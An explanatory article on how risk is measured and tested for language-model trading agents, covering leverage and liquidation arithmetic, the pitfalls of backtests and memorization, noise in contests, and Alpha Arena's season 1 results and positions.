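# Risk-taking by language-model agents in trading and portfolio tasks

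## What these agents do and how their risk is measured

A trading agent is a language model that repeatedly receives market and account data and returns orders, which software executes. Researchers and companies have been building such agents since 2023, and some trade real money. The rest of the system, called the harness, consists of the prompt, the data the model sees, the tools it can call, the user's settings, the rules for valid orders and the schedule the model runs on. Findings about how much risk a model takes therefore apply to that model in a particular harness.

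### The decision cycle

In Alpha Arena, for example, a well-documented contest that the company Nof1 ran in late 2025, six language models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrencies on Hyperliquid, an exchange for perpetual futures. A perpetual future is a contract that tracks an asset's price and never expires. A trader goes long to bet that the price will rise or short to bet that it will fall, and puts up collateral, called margin, that is usually much smaller than the position. Marziano (2026) explains in *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help* that one side's gains are the other side's losses.

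Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a trading loop that ran every two to three minutes. Each time, the harness sent each model a fixed set of instructions and an updated report: recent prices and volumes, technical indicators, available cash, the value of the account and the state of every open position. The model reasoned in text and then returned a structured order with the coin, direction, quantity, leverage, a short justification, a confidence score between 0 and 1 and an exit plan. The exit plan included a profit target, a stop-loss (a price at which software closes the position to limit the loss) and a condition that would void the trade. Software then passed the order to the exchange. The models had no access to their earlier prompts and decisions, except for what the account report repeated.

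On 19 October 2025, for instance, Claude's account stood at $10,258.87, and its only position was in the coin XRP. In its reasoning text, Claude cited bitcoin's upward momentum and proposed committing 40% of the available cash at 20 times leverage. It then placed an order for 0.62 bitcoin at about $107,983, with a stop-loss at $106,361 and a target of $111,000. It stated its confidence as 0.72 and the risk as $997, nearly a tenth of the account. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, Claude reviewed the position 443 times and held it each time, until the price reached the target and the software closed the trade.

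Other harnesses run the loop differently. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two. One called each agent about every five minutes and required exactly one action: buy, sell or observe. The other ran agents at intervals from 15 minutes to four hours, gave them ten tools and let them create their own triggers. In TradeArena, the platform in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a step can also include a risk review before execution and a reflection and memory update after it. The interval alone affects risk, because an agent that runs every four hours cannot respond to a crash that starts and finishes between two calls unless it has already set a stop-loss or trigger.

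### Position size, leverage and liquidation

Notional is the full market value of a position, including the borrowed part. An agent that buys 0.05 bitcoin when the price is $100,000 per bitcoin holds a notional of $5,000. Chosen leverage is the multiple the agent sets for a single position. Hyperliquid's *Margining* gives the margin, or collateral, needed to open a position as its value divided by this leverage, so at 5x the agent puts up $1,000. Effective leverage is total notional divided by the value of the whole account. If the account is worth $10,000 and has no other open positions, its effective leverage is 0.5x, even though the agent chose 5x for the position.

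An agent that chooses higher leverage can still have less of its account at risk. Suppose one agent trades $200 of a $10,000 account at 5x, while another trades its entire $10,000 account at 2x. Their notionals are $1,000 and $20,000, so a 10% fall in the asset costs the first agent $100, or 1% of its account, and the second $2,000, or 20%. In the perpetual-futures fleet that Barton and colleagues recorded, median chosen leverage was 5.0x and median effective leverage was 0.096x, so chosen leverage alone would greatly exaggerate the typical account's exposure.

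It can also be an accurate warning. Claude's bitcoin order raised the account's effective leverage from about 1.2x to about 7.7x. By the early hours of 20 October, the account held three positions with a combined notional value of $91,219. The account was worth $12,296, so its leverage was 7.4x, and a 1% fall in all three coins would have wiped out roughly 7.4% of its value.

Chosen leverage has a second effect, on the point at which the exchange steps in. Liquidation is the forced closing of a position when its collateral is nearly used up. Take a long position opened at a price of 100 with 20x leverage, so that collateral is 5. A fall to 95 would consume all of it, but the exchange acts earlier, once the remaining collateral drops below a minimum called the maintenance margin. Hyperliquid's *Liquidations* puts this minimum between 1.25% and 16.7% of the position's value, depending on the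 asset. If m is the maintenance rate and L the chosen leverage, the fall that triggers liquidation of a long position is

(1/L − m) / (1 − m).

With m at 1.25%, a 20x long reaches liquidation after a fall of 3.8% and a 5x long after a fall of 19.0%. Claude's bitcoin position fits this arithmetic, with a reported liquidation price 3.75% below the entry price. When the maintenance margin is higher, the loss a position can take before liquidation shrinks faster than the leverage figure suggests. *Margin Management*, a community guide to the exchange, gives the example of a $10,000 position in an asset with a 20x limit. The maintenance margin is $250 at any chosen leverage, while the collateral is $1,000 at 10x and $500 at 20x. Doubling the leverage from 10x to 20x therefore cuts the loss the position can take by two thirds, from about $750 to about $250.

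All this holds for isolated margin, where each position has its own collateral and can normally lose no more than that. Under cross margin, Hyperliquid's default, positions share the collateral of the whole account, and the liquidation price does not depend on the leverage setting. A $1,000 long at "20x" in an otherwise idle $10,000 account would not be liquidated even if the price fell to zero. Comparing agents by their distance to liquidation therefore requires knowing the margin mode.

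When Hyperliquid liquidates a position, it first tries to close it in the open market, and the trader keeps any collateral that is left. If the account's equity drops below two thirds of the maintenance margin before the position is closed, a backstop fund takes over the position and its margin.

### Leverage and compound growth

When an account reinvests its gains, its returns multiply, which limits how much leverage is useful even without a risk of liquidation. If an asset rises 10% and then falls 10%, an unleveraged holder ends with 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the starting sum, a loss of 1%. At 5x leverage, the same two moves leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, a loss of 25%, which is 25 times as large.

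Peters (2009), in *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, derives the general rule for prices that follow a standard random-growth model. Leaving out interest on idle cash, the growth rate of a single account over a long time is approximately

g = μL − ½σ²L²,

where μ is the asset's average return per period, σ its volatility (the standard deviation of those returns) and L the effective leverage. The gain from leverage rises in proportion to L and the drag from fluctuations rises with its square, so beyond some point more leverage means less growth. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value, L = μ/σ², which gamblers and investors know from the Kelly criterion.

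For an asset with an average daily return of 0.05% and a daily volatility of 3%, the leverage that maximizes long-run growth is 0.0005 / 0.0009, or about 0.56x. This means holding a little over half the account in the asset and the rest in cash. Growth falls to zero at about 1.1x and is negative beyond that.

| Effective leverage | Average return per day | Compound growth per day | Typical account after 100 days |
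|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56x | 0.03% | 0.01% | +1.4% |
| 1x | 0.05% | 0.005% | +0.5% |
| 2x | 0.10% | −0.08% | −8% |
| 5x | 0.25% | −0.88% | −58% |

At 5x the account shrinks by about 0.9% a day, although the asset rises on average. The average return in the second column is an average over many accounts. If many accounts ran at 5x for 100 days, the mean balance would rise by 28% but the median would fall by 58%, because a few very lucky accounts would hold most of the money.

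Short contests therefore reveal little about excessive leverage. Under the same assumptions, and ignoring liquidation, about four in ten accounts at 5x leverage would still show a profit after 20 days. By Peters's formula, the trend would outweigh the noise only after roughly 290 days.

The formula assumes that someone keeps L constant by trading continuously and at no cost. In *Leverage efficiency*, Peters and Adamou (2011) warn against applying it to positions that start at some leverage and then drift, as an agent's position does when it opens a trade and waits. The formula also assumes that the investor knows μ and σ and that returns have no fat tails. Peters expects these simplifications to overstate the best leverage, so the 0.56x above is, if anything, too high. In daily data on the S&P 500 from 1955 to 2017, Peters and Adamou found that the best constant leverage was close to 1.

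### Drawdown, concentration, Sharpe ratio and skew

Leverage describes the position an agent has taken, and concentration describes the make-up of its portfolio. The other common risk measures describe the agent's past results.

Drawdown is the percentage fall of an account from its highest value so far, and maximum drawdown is the largest such fall. An account that goes from $10,000 to $12,000, then to $9,000 and back to $11,000 has returned 10% with a maximum drawdown of 25%. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) and *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) both use this definition for live agents. Maximum drawdown cannot shrink as a record gets longer, so comparing two agents is fair only over the same period. It also depends on how often the account is valued. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computes it from end-of-day values, which is reasonable for its Chinese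 stock portfolios. With 20x leverage, however, an account could come close to liquidation at noon and recover by the evening, and end-of-day values would not show it.

Concentration is the share of a portfolio held in a few positions, or in positions that move together. The usual index, which *From Knowing to Doing* also reports, is the sum of the squared portfolio weights. Four equal holdings score 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and a portfolio with 70% in one stock and 10% in each of three others scores 0.52. Dividing 1 by the score gives the equivalent number of equal positions, which is 4 for the first portfolio and about 1.9 for the second. The index does not account for correlation. Five cryptocurrencies at 20% each score 0.20, which looks diversified, but they may all fall together. If the weights cover only the stocks, an account with 5% in a single stock and 95% in cash scores 1, the maximum,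 so the cash share should be reported separately.

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. A strategy with an average excess return of 0.1% a day and a daily volatility of 2% has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.05. Multiplying by the square root of 252, the usual number of trading days in a year, gives an annual ratio of 0.79. The ratio therefore depends on the interval over which returns are measured. On 20 October, Claude's prompt displayed a ratio of 0.026 when the account was up 23% in under two and a half days. With a gain that large, a ratio that low must refer to very short intervals.

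A more serious limitation for leveraged agents is that the Sharpe ratio does not change with leverage. Five times the leverage multiplies both the excess return and the volatility by five, so the ratio stays the same. In the example above, an account at 0.56x that grows and an account at 5x that loses more than half its value have the same Sharpe ratio in Peters's model. Nof1 included the ratio in every prompt "to help normalize for risky behavior", but it was the wrong measure for choosing leverage, which was the most dangerous decision open to the models. *StockBench* (2025), a test of agents on stocks, instead ranks models by return, maximum drawdown and the Sortino ratio, which is similar to the Sharpe ratio but counts only downward fluctuations as risk.

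Skew describes the asymmetry of returns. A strategy that gains 0.1% on 99 days out of 100 and loses 9.9% on the remaining day has an average return of zero and a volatility of about 1%. So does its mirror image, which loses 0.1% on 99 days and gains 9.9% on one. Their Sharpe ratios are therefore identical, but their skews are about −9.8 and +9.8. The standard measure of skew, the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the volatility, depends heavily on a few extreme days. Lempérière, Deremble and colleagues (2014), in *Risk Premia*, found the sign of this measure close to random across national stock markets. They propose sorting the days by the size of the move, from smallest to largest, and adding up the profit in that order. If the resulting curve climbs and then drops at the end, the strategy earns on ordinary days and loses on days with large moves. For US stocks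 since 1928, the largest 5% of daily moves wiped out half of what the other 95% had earned.

### Four behaviours that are easy to confuse

Options are the simplest example of how a trader can be on either side of this asymmetry. A put option insures against a fall in price. Suppose a stock trades at $100 and someone pays $1 for the right to sell it at $90 within a month. The buyer, who is long the option, usually loses the dollar but gains $19 if the stock drops to $70. The seller, who is short the option, usually earns the dollar but loses $19 if the stock drops that far.

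Selling such insurance is the classic case of tail-loading, which means earning small, steady gains from positions that lose heavily in rare events. The economist Andrew Lo illustrated this with an invented fund, Capital Decimation Partners. According to the economics blog Econbrowser, the fund would have turned $100 million into $2.7 billion between 1992 and 1999 by selling puts, with a gain in every year, while the S&P 500 would have produced $367 million. An account traded this way shows a smooth rise and a high Sharpe ratio, then a single loss that cancels months or years of gains. Lempérière and colleagues found that selling insurance against volatility in six markets from 1996 to 2014 had a Sharpe ratio of 1.26 and far more negative skew than the US stock market. Across most of the strategies they studied, a higher Sharpe ratio went with a more negative skew, so a good ratio over a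 few quiet months is weak evidence of safety.

Lottery-like buying is the reverse, with frequent small losses and rare large gains, so the account value declines slowly with occasional jumps. Buying options far from the current price has this payoff. A 20x long position on isolated margin, backed by a small part of the account, has it too, because the loss is limited to the collateral and the gain is not. An agent that trades only perpetual futures can produce either payoff through the way it exits positions. Taking profits quickly while letting losses run resembles selling insurance, and cutting losses quickly while letting profits run resembles buying it.

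An agent overbets when its positions are large enough to push its effective leverage above the level that maximises growth, whatever it has bought. Its account swings widely in both directions, with deep drawdowns and often liquidations, and can shrink even while the assets in it rise in price.

An agent chases returns when it buys assets because their prices have just risen. It buys recent winners more often than the range of available assets would explain. The evidence for return chasing has to come from the prices just before each purchase, because the skew of the agent's returns cannot identify it. Lempérière and colleagues measured positive skew for trend following across futures markets, but negative skew for a strategy that buys recent winners among stocks and bets against recent losers.

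One account can combine several of these. An agent that puts half its money at 20x into the day's biggest gainer is both chasing returns and overbetting. Tail-loading is the hardest to detect because the record may not include a large loss. If the 9.9% loss in the earlier example has a 1% chance of occurring each day, a 30-day record will show 30 gains in a row about 74% of the time. Longer records improve detection only slowly. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, calculated that it would take 475 years of data to estimate the probability of an event that occurs in 5% of years with a standard error of one percentage point. For an agent with a few weeks of history, the positions it holds and their losses in a simulated crash are better evidence of tail-loading than its returns.

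## Choosing a test: backtest, paper account, replay or live money

Evidence about an agent's risk-taking comes from four settings. In a backtest, software feeds the agent past prices and news step by step and calculates what its orders would have earned. A paper account uses current prices and simulated money. In a replay, researchers save the exact information an agent received at one moment of a live run and ask a model, once or many times, what it would do. With live money, the agent's orders go to a real market. Each setting leaves out something that matters for risk, and in all of them luck affects the final balance more than most leaderboards reflect.

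### Backtests and the model's memory

A backtest can include a crash, and researchers can run it as often as they like. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six models on three periods of the US stock market. One was 2020, when a fund tracking the S&P 500 lost a third of its value in 23 trading days. The study consists of 91 runs. Researchers can't rerun a live contest, because each trading day happens only once.

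The drawback is that the models learned about those years in training. According to *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o could recall S&P 500 closing values with less than 1% error for dates inside its training period, and that its errors were far larger for later dates. Wang asked a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any market data. It named the right direction 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, which is not clearly different from zero.

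Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, compared trading agents' results before and after the underlying model's training cutoff. They ran five published agent designs on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, trading Nasdaq-100 stocks from April to September 2021 and from July to December 2024. The market rose 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second period and their Sharpe ratios 51% to 62% lower. The researchers also gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 a quiz of 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023. Average scores by question type ranged from 85% to 93%, although a price earned full marks only if it was within 1% of the correct figure.

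The quiz shows that the models had memorized market history, but not that the agents used it when trading. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests separately whether outcomes were memorized and whether they affected forecasts. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that market conditions also change across the cutoff, so a decline in performance is not enough to identify memorization. Even two half-years with the same index return can differ in volatility and in which stocks led. Another experiment in *Profit Mirage* instead altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing earnings reports or replacing price histories with random walks, and 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same. This is consistent with recall, but an agent that neglected its inputs for some other reason would produce the same figures.

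Hiding names and dates only partly prevents a model from using what it remembers of the test period. *MemTrial* (2026) tested portfolio agents with the dates removed. For months before the model's cutoff, the draft allocation that a GPT-4.1 mini agent made without its memory module still beat an equal split between asset classes by 0.13 percentage points a month. For months after the cutoff, it trailed the equal split by 0.10 points a month. Showing the date makes the problem worse in recent models. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 models monthly economic data and asked for market forecasts with the date shown, hidden or falsified. In all six models of the 2026 generation, adding the date alone made forecasts for crisis months more pessimistic relative to those for calm months. When the date was false, the pessimism corresponded to the false date.

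Testing only after the model's training cutoff is safer, provided the cutoff date is right. Jia found that models stopped recalling outcomes as much as eight months before the cutoffs their vendors stated. Starting a test after the stated cutoff therefore errs on the safe side, but comparing results from before and after it puts some months in the wrong group. Xu and colleagues add that failing to elicit a memory does not prove that the model lacks it.

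### Other errors in backtests

Information from the future can also enter through the data. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so a trade at the 16:00 close can use a headline published at 16:05. Wang tested a simple rule of buying after good company news and selling short after bad. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade with dates matched this way, but lost 6.7 when headlines were available only after publication and trades were made at the next opening. The choice of stocks can also introduce information from the future. Wang's 56 companies are large today partly because they did well, and holding all of them in equal amounts returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for the S&P 500 fund.

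One error is to choose an agent's level of risk using the results of the test itself. FinMem, an early trading agent, has a setting for how much risk it is inclined to take, and Xu and colleagues note that its developers chose the value with the highest cumulative return during the test. A riskier setting will usually earn more in a rising market, and the published result then doesn't show how the same setting would perform in a falling one.

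Short backtests also give unstable risk figures. Li, Kim and colleagues reran FinMem on Tesla stock for the original six months in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025). The published maximum drawdown was 10.8%, but the reruns produced 36.4% with GPT-4o and 30.1% with GPT-4o mini. The return dropped from 62% to 5% and 20%, respectively. When they extended the tests to two decades and more than 100 stocks, most of the advantages reported in earlier studies faded.

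Most of these errors make the agent look better than it is, so an unfavorable backtest is more trustworthy than a favorable one. The models in Wang's study may well have known about the crash of 2020, yet with names and dates hidden they held on average 69% of their accounts in stocks at the peak and 14% at the bottom. Memory of the crash cannot have produced such bad timing. If they had sold before the peak, it would have been impossible to tell whether they were being cautious or remembering the crash.

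### Live prices with simulated money

Researchers developed live benchmarks to avoid the memory problem, in which models trade in past markets but have training data that covers what came next. *Time Travel is Cheating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents one called DeepFund, which uses only market data published after each model's cutoff. Nine models each managed $100,000 across the five largest stock holdings of Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway for 24 trading days, from 17 March to 17 April 2025. The period included the announcement of US tariffs and a sharp fall in stocks. Only Grok 3 mini made a profit, of 1.1%, while the S&P 500 lost 6.9%. DeepSeek-V3 had the deepest drawdown, at 14.5%.

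DeepFund's "live" test used simulated money and charged no transaction fees. Four of the nine models have a listed release date of April 2025, after the trading period began, so the researchers presumably filled in part of those records afterwards. Filling them in later does no harm if the prices postdate the training data, but one of the four, GLM-4-Air, has no published training cutoff. Li, Shi and colleagues warn that a short, volatile period may favor particular styles of trading. The models that held more cash were not tested in a long market rise.

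Paper accounts on perpetual futures leave out more costs. Barton and colleagues work at the DX Research Group (DXRG), which ran the two production fleets in the previous section. They report that in DXRG's perpetual-futures fleet, which was mostly paper accounts, the simulation charged neither slippage (the gap between the price an agent sees and the price it gets) nor funding (the regular payment between holders of long and short positions that keeps the contract close to the asset's price). The simulation can therefore understate the cost of holding a popular long position for days.

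The liquidation rule mattered more for risk. The simulation used a maintenance margin of 0.4% of the position, while the real exchange used 2.5% for an asset with a 20x limit. By the formula in the previous section, a 20x long on such an asset is liquidated after a fall of 2.6% on the exchange and 4.6% in the simulation. If the price dips by 3.5% and then recovers, a trader on the exchange loses a position that would survive in the simulation and might show a profit. Barton and colleagues estimate that their simulation liquidated positions roughly twice as late as the exchange would have, so their liquidation counts are too low.

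Trading costs can also change how an unleveraged agent is judged. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of TradingAgents, a system that divides the work among several model roles, in which the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.43 before costs to 0.22 after them. A paper account is still a good way to observe an agent's choices. The agent decides the leverage, size and direction of each order, and unless the prompt indicates that the money is simulated, the model receives the same text as it would with real money. However, simulated fills affect later decisions, because an agent that should have been liquidated continues to trade.

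### Replays of captured situations

Comparing two models in live trading is difficult because their accounts soon diverge. After a day, one may hold three losing positions and the other only cash, so they face different decisions. A replay avoids this problem by giving every model the same saved situation. In June 2026 DXRG ran three models on 416 situations from seven days of its fleet's trading. Barton and colleagues scored each choice by regret, meaning how much less it returned than the best available action. The models' average regrets were between 263.3 and 264.4 basis points, far too close to rank the models.

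Replays can also measure consistency. In a version that required the models to open a position, the researchers presented each situation three times. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of situations, while two Qwen 3.7 models did so in about 90% to 95%. These changes did not measurably affect the quality of the selections, which was close to chance throughout. But they matter for judging risk, because one run of an inconsistent model is a poor guide to the positions it will take in the next.

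The consequences of a model's orders don't accumulate in a replay. If a model responds to a saved situation with a 20x order, the next situation still contains the original agent's account, not the account that order would have produced. Researchers therefore can't use a replay to measure drawdown, liquidation or how the model responds to its own losses. They can insert a past loss into the saved account and see whether the next order grows, but they need a running account to study a series of orders that each depend on the last.

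### Live money

Only live trading includes real execution, real funding payments and the exchange's own liquidation engine. Most live records are short, and each covers only one sequence of market conditions. The newspaper Business Standard reported in 2026 that trading arenas for AI models tend to run only briefly, perhaps because the models mostly lose money. It cited the blog Flat Circle, which counted 11 such arenas. Every arena had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two, so hearing only about the winners would give a misleading impression that the models trade well.

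Public results can also make agents look less profitable than they are. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* (2026) that the results of public trading bots were so far "indistinguishable from random". He expects anyone who finds a working method to keep quiet about it. Public records are therefore a biased sample of how much money agents can make, but they are less biased on how agents size positions, as long as the organizers publish every account.

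### How much of a result is noise

In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) compared Alpha Arena's results with those of a program he wrote to trade at random in the same six cryptocurrencies, with leverage and trading frequency similar to the models'. In late October 2025, when the two leading models had more than doubled their money, about 10% of the random runs did as well as the best model. But the leader was the best of six models, so the fair comparison is with the best of six random traders. If six random traders acted independently, the chance that at least one would do that well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The true figure is probably lower because the models traded the same coins. By the end of the contest, most of the models had lost money, and Ross found that none had done better than random.

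His program took the leverage as given, so the simulation cannot show whether the models chose their leverage sensibly. It suggests that high leverage can occasionally produce a spectacular gain without any skill in picking trades.

DXRG measured the noise in its own fleet by running identical copies of a prompt template as if they were competing versions, a control called a null arm. Barton and colleagues report that the copies' profits and losses still differed by about $3,500, so they treat any smaller difference between real alternatives as noise. Identical set-ups also produced different results when their schedules were 15 minutes apart. One pair ended at −$88 and +$21, another at +$17 and −$38, and a third at +$9 and −$75.

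A large number of trades is weaker evidence than it seems, because positions opened on the same day share the same market moves and agents often act together. In DXRG's earlier fleet, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. Barton and colleagues found that confidence intervals that treat every position as independent were about 2.5 times too narrow, and they now count market days instead. Interval width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with a factor of 2.5, 6,400 positions carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

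Checking results repeatedly as data arrive increases false discoveries. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. One p-value in DXRG's data moved from 0.0067 to 0.19 and back down to 0.0277 as new days were added. Someone who stopped at the first value would have announced a finding. DXRG retracted three of its results, two of them after checking which calendar days each group of agents had traded on.

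Backtests on stocks are noisy as well. In Wang's study, two runs of the same model over the same period, differing only in the random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst of the six models in 2026 were 8.7 points apart, so the models' ranking could easily have been different with only one run of each.

### Why risk choices are measurable before skill

The return on a trade depends on the agent's decision and on what the market does next, and most of the noise comes from the market. The agent chooses the asset, position size and leverage before the market responds, so an order at 20x leverage is equally risky whether the price then rises or falls.

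Suppose a harness offers 100 coins, ten of which have just risen sharply, and an agent picks from those ten in 30 of its first 60 orders. Random choice would give about six. The sampling error on the agent's 50% share is roughly 6.5 percentage points, so the preference is clear even if the orders are far from independent. Barton and colleagues give a general rule that such selection ratios can be measured in a day, while measures based on profit need weeks.

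A month of trading is long enough to identify a very volatile account but too short to identify a profitable strategy. The asset from the previous section has an average daily return of 0.05% and a daily volatility of 3%. After 30 days, the standard error of the average return is 3% / √30, or 0.55%, which is eleven times the average itself. The standard error of the volatility is only about 13% of its value if returns follow a normal distribution.

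Wang's backtests show the same contrast. Alpha is the part of a return that exposure to the market and to common investment styles does not explain. In a single run of about a year, the alpha estimate had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points a year. If that error shrinks with the square root of time, it would take about 23 years for a true alpha of 3% a year to equal two standard errors. But when Wang added a rule to the prompt asking for 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets, GPT-5.6 Luna's share in stocks fell in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. If the rule had no effect, all six pairs would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time.

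Measuring an agent's risk choices takes less time than measuring its skill, but the test needs to cover rising and falling markets, and accounts in profit and in loss. A short test only shows how the agent behaves under the conditions in which it ran. An agent that uses 5x leverage throughout a calm week may use 20x after a loss, and collecting more orders from the calm week will not reveal this.

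### A checklist for published results

Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of language-model trading and found none that fully documented the timing of information, the model's possible memory of the period, the choice of assets, the trading costs or the selection of the final set-up. Readers usually have to look for these details themselves.

1. Did the orders reach a real market? If not, look for the treatment of fees, slippage, funding and liquidation.
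2. Does the test begin after the training cutoff of every model in it? If it does not, treat good returns and small drawdowns as a best case.
3. When did the researchers choose the assets, the prompt and the risk setting? A choice made after seeing the test results invalidates the score.
4. How far apart are identical runs? Ignore differences between models that are smaller than this.
5. How many market days does the record cover, and did the agents under comparison trade on the same ones?
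6. How would random trades with the same leverage and frequency have done? For a contest winner, compare with the best of as many random traders as there were contestants.
7. Does the report give effective leverage, position sizes, cash and drawdown within the day? Without them, a high return may reflect nothing more than a large bet.
8. Did the market fall sharply at any point? If not, the drawdown figure describes only good conditions.

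## What the real-money contests showed

Alpha Arena is the best-documented contest in which language models have traded real money. Nof1 ran its first season on cryptocurrencies in October and November 2025. Season 1.5 followed a few weeks later and used contracts that track US technology stocks. Most accounts lost money in both seasons.

### Season 1: six models and six coins

The first season lasted 17 days, from 18 October to 3 November 2025. The contestants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max. Nof1 gave them all the same prompts and market data, but no news, and used the highest reasoning setting for every model except Qwen3-Max. The models could trade perpetual futures on bitcoin, ether, SOL, BNB, DOGE and XRP, and their only goal was to maximize profit. The leverage limit was 20x, according to *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？*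 (2026), an article about both seasons on the Chinese news portal Sina.

At each call, a model could open a long position, open a short position, hold or close, but it couldn't add to a position or close part of one. The ban on adding blocked one common form of loss chasing, buying more of a coin as it falls, although a model could still open a new position in a different coin. Cautious adjustments were expensive, because a model could halve a position only by closing all of it and paying fees again to open a smaller one.

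### How the prompt encouraged large positions

In early test runs, the models traded too often and took tiny profits that fees erased. Nof1 therefore rewrote the prompt to require an exit plan for every trade and encourage fewer, larger, high-conviction positions. It also introduced leverage and tied the size of each position to the model's stated confidence. Nof1 thus chose part of the risk that the accounts took in season 1.

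Making fewer trades with more distant profit targets reduces the share of profit lost to fees, but leverage does not, because the exchange charges its fee on the notional value of the position. Suppose that opening and closing a position costs 0.1% of the notional, and the price moves 0.15% in the trader's favor. A $10,000 position gains $15 and pays $10 in fees. With five times the leverage, the position is $50,000, which gains $75 and pays $50. Fees take two thirds of the profit in both cases, but a bad trade loses five times as much with the added leverage. Nof1 had other reasons for allowing leverage: it is the usual way to trade perpetual futures, it produces results sooner, and it stress-tests the models' risk management.

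Linking position size to confidence also meant that a model that tended to report high confidence would bet more. In the runs before the launch, Qwen reported the highest confidence and took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's and Gemini's. The sizing instructions were in the system prompt, which Nof1 had not published at the time of the contest, so outsiders could not judge how strongly the instructions encouraged large positions.

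Small details of the prompt also mattered. Early versions listed market data from newest to oldest, and several models read it as oldest to newest even when a note explained the order, which made falling prices look like rising ones. Nof1 had also used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, and some models became inconsistent or indecisive until it defined the terms. Both problems affect the size and direction of a model's trades for reasons unrelated to its attitude to risk.

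### Final balances and drawdowns

Only Qwen and DeepSeek finished with a profit. The table gives the returns Sina reported and the balances they imply. The last column gives the smallest maximum drawdown consistent with the known balances, and the true drawdowns may be much larger.

| Model | Return | Final balance | Highest known balance | Maximum drawdown, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.32% | $12,232 | over $20,000 | 39% |
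| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.89% | $10,489 | over $20,000 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.81% | $6,919 | $12,296 | 44% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | $5,470 | $10,000 (start) | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.71% | $4,329 | $10,000 (start) | 57% |
| GPT-5 | −62.66% | $3,734 | $10,000 (start) | 63% |

The six accounts together fell from $60,000 to about $43,200, a loss of 28%. Asianet Newsable gives the same figure for GPT-5, and Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports that it lost more than 62%. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, an undated guide from a cryptocurrency website, lists a 75% loss for GPT-5 at one point during the season. If that is accurate, the account fell to about $2,500 and then regained almost half of that amount before the end.

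Ross writes in *Zero alpha* that the two leaders, Qwen and DeepSeek, peaked at more than double their starting balances around 27 October. Qwen won the contest with a final gain of 22%, so it lost at least 39% of its account in the last week. Anyone who had started copying its trades on 27 October would have lost at least that much. DeepSeek finished second after losing at least 48% over the same week.

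The results in these accounts look more like overbetting than tail-loading. The two leaders doubled their money in ten days, then lost most of the profit in seven. Ross's random trader used similar leverage and produced similar account-value curves.

The models behind these results traded very differently. Sina counted 43 trades by Qwen, which spent most of the season without a position and tended to use high leverage when it opened one. Gemini made 238 trades. If each trade had been as large as the account and had cost 0.1% to open and close, fees would have consumed about a fifth of Gemini's money. Claude almost never bet on a falling price, while Grok and Gemini often did.

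Nof1 also noticed that in the runs before the launch, Qwen set the narrowest stop-losses and profit targets, while Grok and DeepSeek usually set the widest. A large position with a narrow stop can appear as safe as a small one with a wide stop. A $50,000 position with a stop 1% away risks $500, and so does a $10,000 position with a stop 5% away. But a stop-loss only limits the loss if someone is willing to trade near that price. If the market drops 10% in one jump, the first position loses $5,000 and the second loses $1,000. An agent that combines large positions with narrow stops can therefore lose more in a sudden crash than it would expect from its own risk estimates.

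Nof1 warned that rankings changed from one run to the next and that early results might be luck. It found the differences in behavior more consistent. But Sina points out that the season had no comparison with simply holding bitcoin and couldn't separate the models' own habits from the effect of the prompt's risk rules.

### Claude's account on 20 October

Nof1 published complete account details for one moment of the season. At 01:54 New York time on 20 October, Claude held three long positions in an account worth $12,296.

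| Coin | Notional | Share of exposure | Chosen leverage | Fall to stop-loss | Fall to liquidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | $68,732 | 75% | 20x | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| XRP | $12,654 | 14% | 8x | 10.7% | 15.5% |
| Ether | $9,834 | 11% | 15x | 4.3% | 5.3% |

The notional totals $91,219, which gives the effective leverage of 7.4x mentioned earlier. The account also held $4,305 in available cash, 35% of its value. This cash was collateral Claude had not yet used, so it was not the sign of caution it would be in an account without borrowing.

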